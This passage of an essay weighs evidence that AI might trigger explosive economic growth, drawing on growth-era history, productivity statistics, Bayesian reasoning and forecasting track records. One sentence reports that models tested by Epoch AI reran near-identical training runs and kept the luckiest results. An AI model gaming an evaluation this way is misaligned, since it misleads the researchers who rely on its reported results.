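Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at a factor of about twelve. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, progress could soon become far faster. Her arithmetic also illustrates Jones's argument. Researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments need computers that they can't speed up in the same way. If computing power stayed on its earlier trend, even a hundredfold gain in labour would make software progress only ten times as fast. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

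AI still does much worse when it has to carry out research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips to match a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which is the look-elsewhere effect again, but produced deliberately. Newer models that had probably learned the human method during training did better, but still fell short of it.

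Other tests of unsupervised work support the same conclusion. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks overstate how close full automation is, because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

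These results are compatible with METR's, because a tool can speed up nearly every step of a researcher's day and still be unable to run a project from start to finish. Under Jones's theory, the important measure is how much of the work remains for people. Epoch AI has begun to track this by rating more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate them. The ratings are its own staff's judgments, but repeating them would show whether people are still doing the same few tasks or whether those are being automated too. Benchmarks alone may become less useful for this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

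All of this is evidence about an input to the economy. A doubling of speed is a jump of 1 in Hanson's units, and so far METR has measured it at only one company. Computing has improved much faster than that for much longer without changing overall growth. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, halving about every 11 months. Yet American productivity growth, after allowing for the amounts of labour and capital in use, peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.

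### Telling a new mode from a boom

Nordhaus used his model to work out what should appear in ordinary economic statistics if computing were about to take over growth. He defined the "singularity" as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year, and published these results in 2017. The last column considers whether an ordinary investment boom could produce the same sign:

| What should appear | Nordhaus's result | Could a boom produce it? |
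| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Not easily |
| Rising productivity growth | No | Yes |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about 100 years from the threshold | Yes, for a while |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Yes, for a while |
| Rising share of information technology in all capital | Yes, but more than 100 years from the threshold | Yes |
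| Productivity rising in industries outside information technology | No | Less easily |

Productivity growth is the most obvious sign to watch, but Nordhaus warned that it is a poor one on its own because many other things can raise it. Output is an even worse sign, because spending on building a data centre counts towards it immediately, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. A rush to build data centres would also raise the share of information technology in the capital stock. A building boom that ended in disappointment could therefore produce four of the six signs together.

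A rise in productivity outside the technology industry would be harder to dismiss. Nordhaus included this measure to check whether official figures were missing the benefits of computing. If statisticians underestimate improvements in software, the industries that use it, such as banks, hospitals and shops, should appear to produce more from the same inputs. He found no broad acceleration in productivity outside the technology industry up to 2014. If AI began to replace labour across the economy, productivity should rise in many industries at once and keep rising after spending on data centres levelled off.

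Figures that Jones collected in February 2026 partly update two of the other tests. Income per head in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration. Information technology's share of American value added has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985, although computers have spread throughout the economy. Jones explains that computer prices fell so quickly that the share of spending going to computers rose little. If computing were taking over the economy as in Nordhaus's simulation, its share would be climbing towards 100 percent.

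AI could be affecting growth even if the growth rate stays steady. Jones considers the possibility that electricity, computers and the internet each kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer. In that case AI would be one more general-purpose technology, and the growth trend would show no visible break.

Duration would also help separate the two. Half of the national booms that Pritchett and Summers studied lasted nine years or less, so a few very good years would prove little. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition rules out another false alarm, a quick recovery from a crash, by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year.

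The share of income that goes to the owners of capital may be the most useful early sign, because in Nordhaus's simulation it rises well before growth explodes. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. In the American data, capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Some of that rise may come from housing or mismeasurement. Even at four times that pace, the share would take about 21 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent, so a transition driven by this mechanism should be visible in the national accounts long before the economy doubles in months or weeks.

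## Weighing the series against causal reasoning about AI

Most of the signs Nordhaus looked for have not appeared, and nobody can test the models of AI and growth until AI does much more of the world's work. A forecaster therefore has to combine a very short series with a causal argument about something that has never happened. Forecasters who do this reach very different answers, and debate has not brought them closer.

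In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 5 percent and the median expert at 25 percent. The groups then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other side would say. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters ended at 2.5 percent and the experts stayed at 25. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, and they did not converge either.

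The essay's author doubts that growth will explode, but thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people are therefore right not to move far from their initial beliefs. If so, the past transitions may matter most as a guide to what those initial beliefs should be.

### The case for measured quantities

Hanson relies on the series because he thinks people invent concepts far more easily than they test them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes a 2008 post in which Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and theories. He wanted people to test new ideas on familiar subjects, where mistakes show up quickly, before applying them to the distant future. Economists have used output and growth rates for decades, but nobody has observed a machine redesign itself until it far surpassed its makers.

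He also warned that errors accumulate when a forecast depends on many details. If a forecast needs ten things to be true and each has a 90 percent chance, all ten are true only 35 percent of the time. But the growth forecast has four premises of its own. The modes must be real, the transitions must be alike, the next one must come from the same distribution, and growth must not reach a limit first. If each has an 80 percent chance, all four are true 41 percent of the time.

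Hanson later combined the series with a view about what would cause the next transition. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he named AI as the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of software copies of human brains, and thought that a further transition might follow within a year or two. Based on past trends, he expected the next transition to last about a decade, which he thought would give developers plenty of time to notice if their systems were misbehaving.

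The estimate of a decade is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. In his CES model, the change to industry takes 430 years, or about 0.47 of a farming doubling time. The same fraction of today's 19-year doubling time is nine years. But the change to farming took 2,400 years, only about 0.01 of a hunting doubling time, and the same fraction of 19 years is eleven weeks. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on the next transition resembling the change to industry rather than the change to farming.

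Measured trends can also conflict. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu discuss Hanson's extrapolation of the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is still very small, so the trend implies that full automation will take centuries, a conclusion they reject. Hanson's work on output, by contrast, led him to expect a new growth mode within about a century. Both forecasts can be right only if something other than AI causes the transition, or if AI causes it while automating only a small share of the economy. Both extrapolate measured trends, so a preference for such trends gives no reason to choose one over the other.

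### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that a trend is safe to extend only while its causes stay the same. He later connected this objection with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976.

Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, which relates unemployment to inflation. In the available data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a period when the American central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it stopped trying, employers and workers began to expect high inflation and allowed for it in their decisions. The curve shifted, and by the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what people want and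 what constrains them, because these remain the same when the policy changes.

Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed the same trend continuing after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superhuman machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. He argued that engineers produce the trend, so engineers who work much faster should produce a faster one. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the computers, the next doublings should take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, with speed reaching infinity 36 months after the start. He did not believe these numbers, but he did believe that progress would speed up.

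One commenter answered in 2008 that computers already helped design chips and the doubling time had not shortened, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a later finding by Bloom and other economists that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, that period contains 21.5 doublings, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more research than the one before.

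Suppose AI then did all the research, and ran twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling would need 1.14 times as much work as the one before, but the researchers would be twice as fast, so it would take 57 percent as long. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months. The whole series would end in under five years, compared with four if the work never got harder. The commenter's explanation is correct, but the added work barely slows the acceleration. A better objection, which Thorstad also makes, is that building chip factories would not speed up as much as the research.

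The Lucas critique gives a reason to distrust a trend but doesn't supply a replacement. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague predictions and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he still thought Hanson's forecasts would be too low. Hanson modelled an economy that could copy human minds, while Yudkowsky expected larger gains from minds that were faster, bigger or better designed. Hanson replied that leaving these out of a model did not mean he thought them negligible, since every useful model leaves out something important.

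The critique also applies less well to growth modes than to Moore's law. Human engineers have always driven Moore's law, but the causes of growth in Hanson's series had already changed twice, when people took up farming and then industry. If the jumps stayed about the same size through both changes, they might do so through a third. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the similarity is more than luck, and the similarity is weak outside the CES model. It also can't justify a very precise prediction. Yudkowsky complained that nobody should be able to say that the next mode will double the economy in between a month and a year, and the prediction intervals support him. The 95 percent range based on only the two economic jumps ran from a slight slowdown to a doubling time of 85 minutes.

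### What the past transitions would have to share

*A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), by the philosopher John Norton, explains when a few cases are enough to support a general conclusion. It compares two arguments of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, so all samples do. The first argument is excellent and the second is poor, because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

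Norton concluded that facts about the subject, rather than any general rule, justify an induction. With the right fact, a single case can be enough. Marie Curie described radium chloride crystals from tiny samples and could be confident that other samples would match, because crystallographers already knew that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form.

On this theory, counting transitions is less important than finding out whether "growth transition" is more like "bismuth" or more like "wax". Hanson's thresholds could be the shared fact. If they exist, they would justify expecting further transitions as long as there were more thresholds to cross, but not jumps of about seven doublings, because crossing a threshold doesn't determine how much faster the economy then grows. Predicting the size of a jump would require explaining why farming and industry each made growth more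 than a hundred times faster, instead of ten times or ten thousand.

Kremer's feedback between people and ideas does better by this standard, because the same facts explain both why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. They would also justify expecting growth to accelerate again if AI restored the feedback. But this is an argument about AI, supported by history, and it doesn't depend on dividing history into modes.

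A standard objection to Norton is that people also learned the facts about elements and crystals by induction, so every induction seems to need another to justify it. He accepts this and replies that the facts of a mature science support each other. The economics of growth eras is not a mature science, and the facts that might justify the forecast are about as uncertain as the forecast itself.

### How much history should change a starting belief

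Several people who have studied the long-run data closely give it modest weight. Christiano summed up its implications for an approaching takeoff as "maybe, maybe not". He still considered this an important change from the usual assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also led him to dismiss the argument that this can't be an unusually important century because most centuries aren't. Beyond that, he thought people should look at what is happening in technology. He told Garfinkel that this view would not change even if he were wrong on every point they disagreed about.

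Roodman thinks that crude models can improve forecasts in two ways. People who know a subject well can average a model's prediction with their own, and a prediction that contradicts theirs can make them re-examine their assumptions. He also points out that even a small amount of belief in an extreme model can matter a great deal, because the consequences would be enormous if the model were right. Half of his simulated histories reach infinity by 2047, so someone who gives the model only a 5 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expects ordinary growth, should still put the chance of an explosion by then at about 2.5 percent.

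Thorstad argues that claims with a low prior probability need correspondingly strong evidence, and that the growth assumptions behind an "intelligence explosion" don't have it. Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. He also observes that many supporters of the idea treat a short burst of fast progress as evidence that the pace will last through many rounds of improvement.

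His other argument is weaker. He cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is a kind of exponential improvement.

Thorstad argues against the claim that a machine will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. The distinction matters because an economy could grow ten times faster by using many AI workers no more intelligent than the people they replaced. The historical record also affects which claims count as extraordinary. A tenfold rise in the growth rate looks absurd if we consider only the last 150 years, but much less so if we consider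 the last 12,000.

### The evidence needed to reach even odds

In 2022, Erdil used the series as a starting point and calculated how much evidence about AI would be needed to overcome it. His model gave a 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings of output (about 38 years), or odds of roughly 1 to 6.

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the starting odds by it gives the new odds:

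new odds = starting odds × Bayes factor

To turn odds of 1 to 6 into even odds, the Bayes factor must be about 6. The world would have to be six times more likely to look as it does if a transition is coming within two doublings than if it isn't. Other starting points from the same series need more or less evidence:

| Starting point | Chance within two doublings | Bayes factor for even odds | Chance after a factor of 2 | Chance after a factor of 6 | Chance after a factor of 20 |
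| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto model | 5% | 19 | 10% | 24% | 51% |
| Exponential, if 60% sure a transition will ever come | 8.4% | 11 | 15% | 35% | 65% |
| Exponential | 14% | 6 | 25% | 49% | 77% |
| Exponential, with one imaginary event added | 20% | 4 | 33% | 60% | 83% |

Erdil thought the evidence available in 2022 fell far short of a factor of 6. Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, commented that a prior based on so few transitions was weak, and that it would be unsurprising if a large amount of evidence about AI overwhelmed it. The table partly supports him, since a factor of 20 raises even the most cautious starting point to about one half, but an update that large requires strong evidence to be available.

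AI is far more capable now than in 2022, and almost nobody expected it to improve so quickly. This progress is evidence that a transition is coming only if it was more likely with a transition coming than without one. If AI as good as today's had a 10 percent chance of existing by 2026 either way, the Bayes factor would be 1. Even if such AI was certain to exist by now given a transition less than 38 years away, the factor would reach 6 only if the AI had about a one in six chance of existing otherwise.

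People disagree mainly about whether recent progress in AI is evidence that growth will speed up dramatically. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue, yet they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They would expect to see superb AI even if growth only reached 4 or 5 percent, so to them its existence is hardly evidence of anything faster. Someone who thinks that AI this good will soon replace most workers, and that growth will follow, would treat the same facts as much stronger evidence.

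More benchmark results can't settle this, because they bear only on how soon AI will be able to do most human work. Davidson estimates a 30 percent chance of explosive growth given advanced enough AI, so the chance would still be 30 percent even if such AI were certain. Raising that estimate would take evidence about the step from capable AI to explosive growth, such as companies replacing whole teams and then expanding production, or productivity rising quickly in industries that don't make software. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) presents the question as easier to settle than Asterisk does. It covers forecasts that AI will add anything from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth, and traces their differences to three assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test.

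The lack of any large effect on output so far is weak evidence against a transition. Erdil estimated from past cases that the first signs appear less than half a doubling time ahead, which is now less than a decade. If a transition is equally likely at any time in the next 38 years, there is about a 26 percent chance that signs would already be visible. Not seeing them lowers the 14 percent estimate to about 11 percent.

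Erdil's own forecasts have become much more aggressive. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil now gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That was about one doubling away when he wrote in 2022, and his exponential model gave only a 7 percent chance of a transition by 2040. If full automation counts as a transition, going from 7 to 50 percent requires a Bayes factor of about 13. He may have changed his mind about the model as well as the evidence, and automation might not speed up growth immediately. But the series no longer dominates his view, even though he built a forecast on it and defended it against more excited forecasters.

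### Counting the same history twice

The Bayes factor is easy to exaggerate by counting the historical record twice. Barnett argued that long-run growth matters mainly because it supports a model in which population and technology drive each other, and that this model predicts explosive growth from AI. That is a legitimate use of history. But the 14 percent already comes from the history of growth, so the model's fit to that history is not a reason to raise it.

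Suppose someone thinks the model's success in explaining the past should multiply the odds by 3, and recent progress in AI should multiply them by 2. Together, these factors raise the probability from the prior of 14 percent to 49 percent. If the first factor rests on the same record as the prior, only the second should count, and the probability is 25 percent.

A forecaster can avoid counting the record twice by using it only to set the prior or only to test the model. Some support for the models is independent of the record. Bloom's figures on research productivity come from recent decades, and the cost of computing for an AI worker does not depend on ancient populations. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies is partly independent, because it uses differences between places as well as the world total. Erdil told Barnett that he did not think the long-run data supported the model much,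 and that his belief in the importance of population came mostly from elsewhere.

Sceptics can also count evidence twice. Erdil's 14 percent already allows for the ten doublings of the industrial era that have passed without a transition, so lowering it because growth has been steady since the nineteenth century would count those doublings again.

Evidence about AI can overlap as well. Better models, fast-growing revenue and faster research at AI companies might each seem to double the odds. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability from 14 percent to 57 percent. But better models at least partly cause the other two, so the combined factor is smaller. If revenue and research speed add no information beyond the models, the factor is 2 and the probability rises to 25 percent.

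### How forecasts of AI have fared

Hanson's view that simple trends beat detailed reasoning is testable, at least for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic: developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

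AI's progress surprised people most in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which he had given a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

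AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says that forecasters could not tell in early 2025 whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. He often chose a number halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Simply extrapolating the recent trend would have beaten his forecasts, which counts in Hanson's favor, but averaging over a longer record would have done worse. Company insiders did better than superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, although in Kahneman's experiments the people closest to a project usually made the worst forecasts.

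Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Most of the other forecasts were also close, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters did fairly well at predicting results on familiar tests over one year. The large errors in Todd's comparison were mostly in forecasts that covered longer periods and abilities AI had not yet shown.

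These results are a good reason to expect AI to reach a given ability sooner than cautious forecasters say. They tell us much less about economic growth. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Many of the misses also share a single cause, the faster trend after 2024, so a dozen underestimated benchmarks amount to far fewer than twelve independent errors.

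Eighteen months is also very short compared with a growth era. It is about 8 percent of the time output takes to double, and Erdil's exponential model gives a 0.6 percent chance of a transition in that period. Someone five times as confident would have said 3 percent. When no transition comes, the evidence favours the first forecast by a factor of only 1.02, which is almost no help in judging who is right. Waiting longer helps little. If one person gives a 14 percent chance of a transition within 38 years and another gives 50 percent, 38 years without one would favour the first person by a factor of just 1.7.
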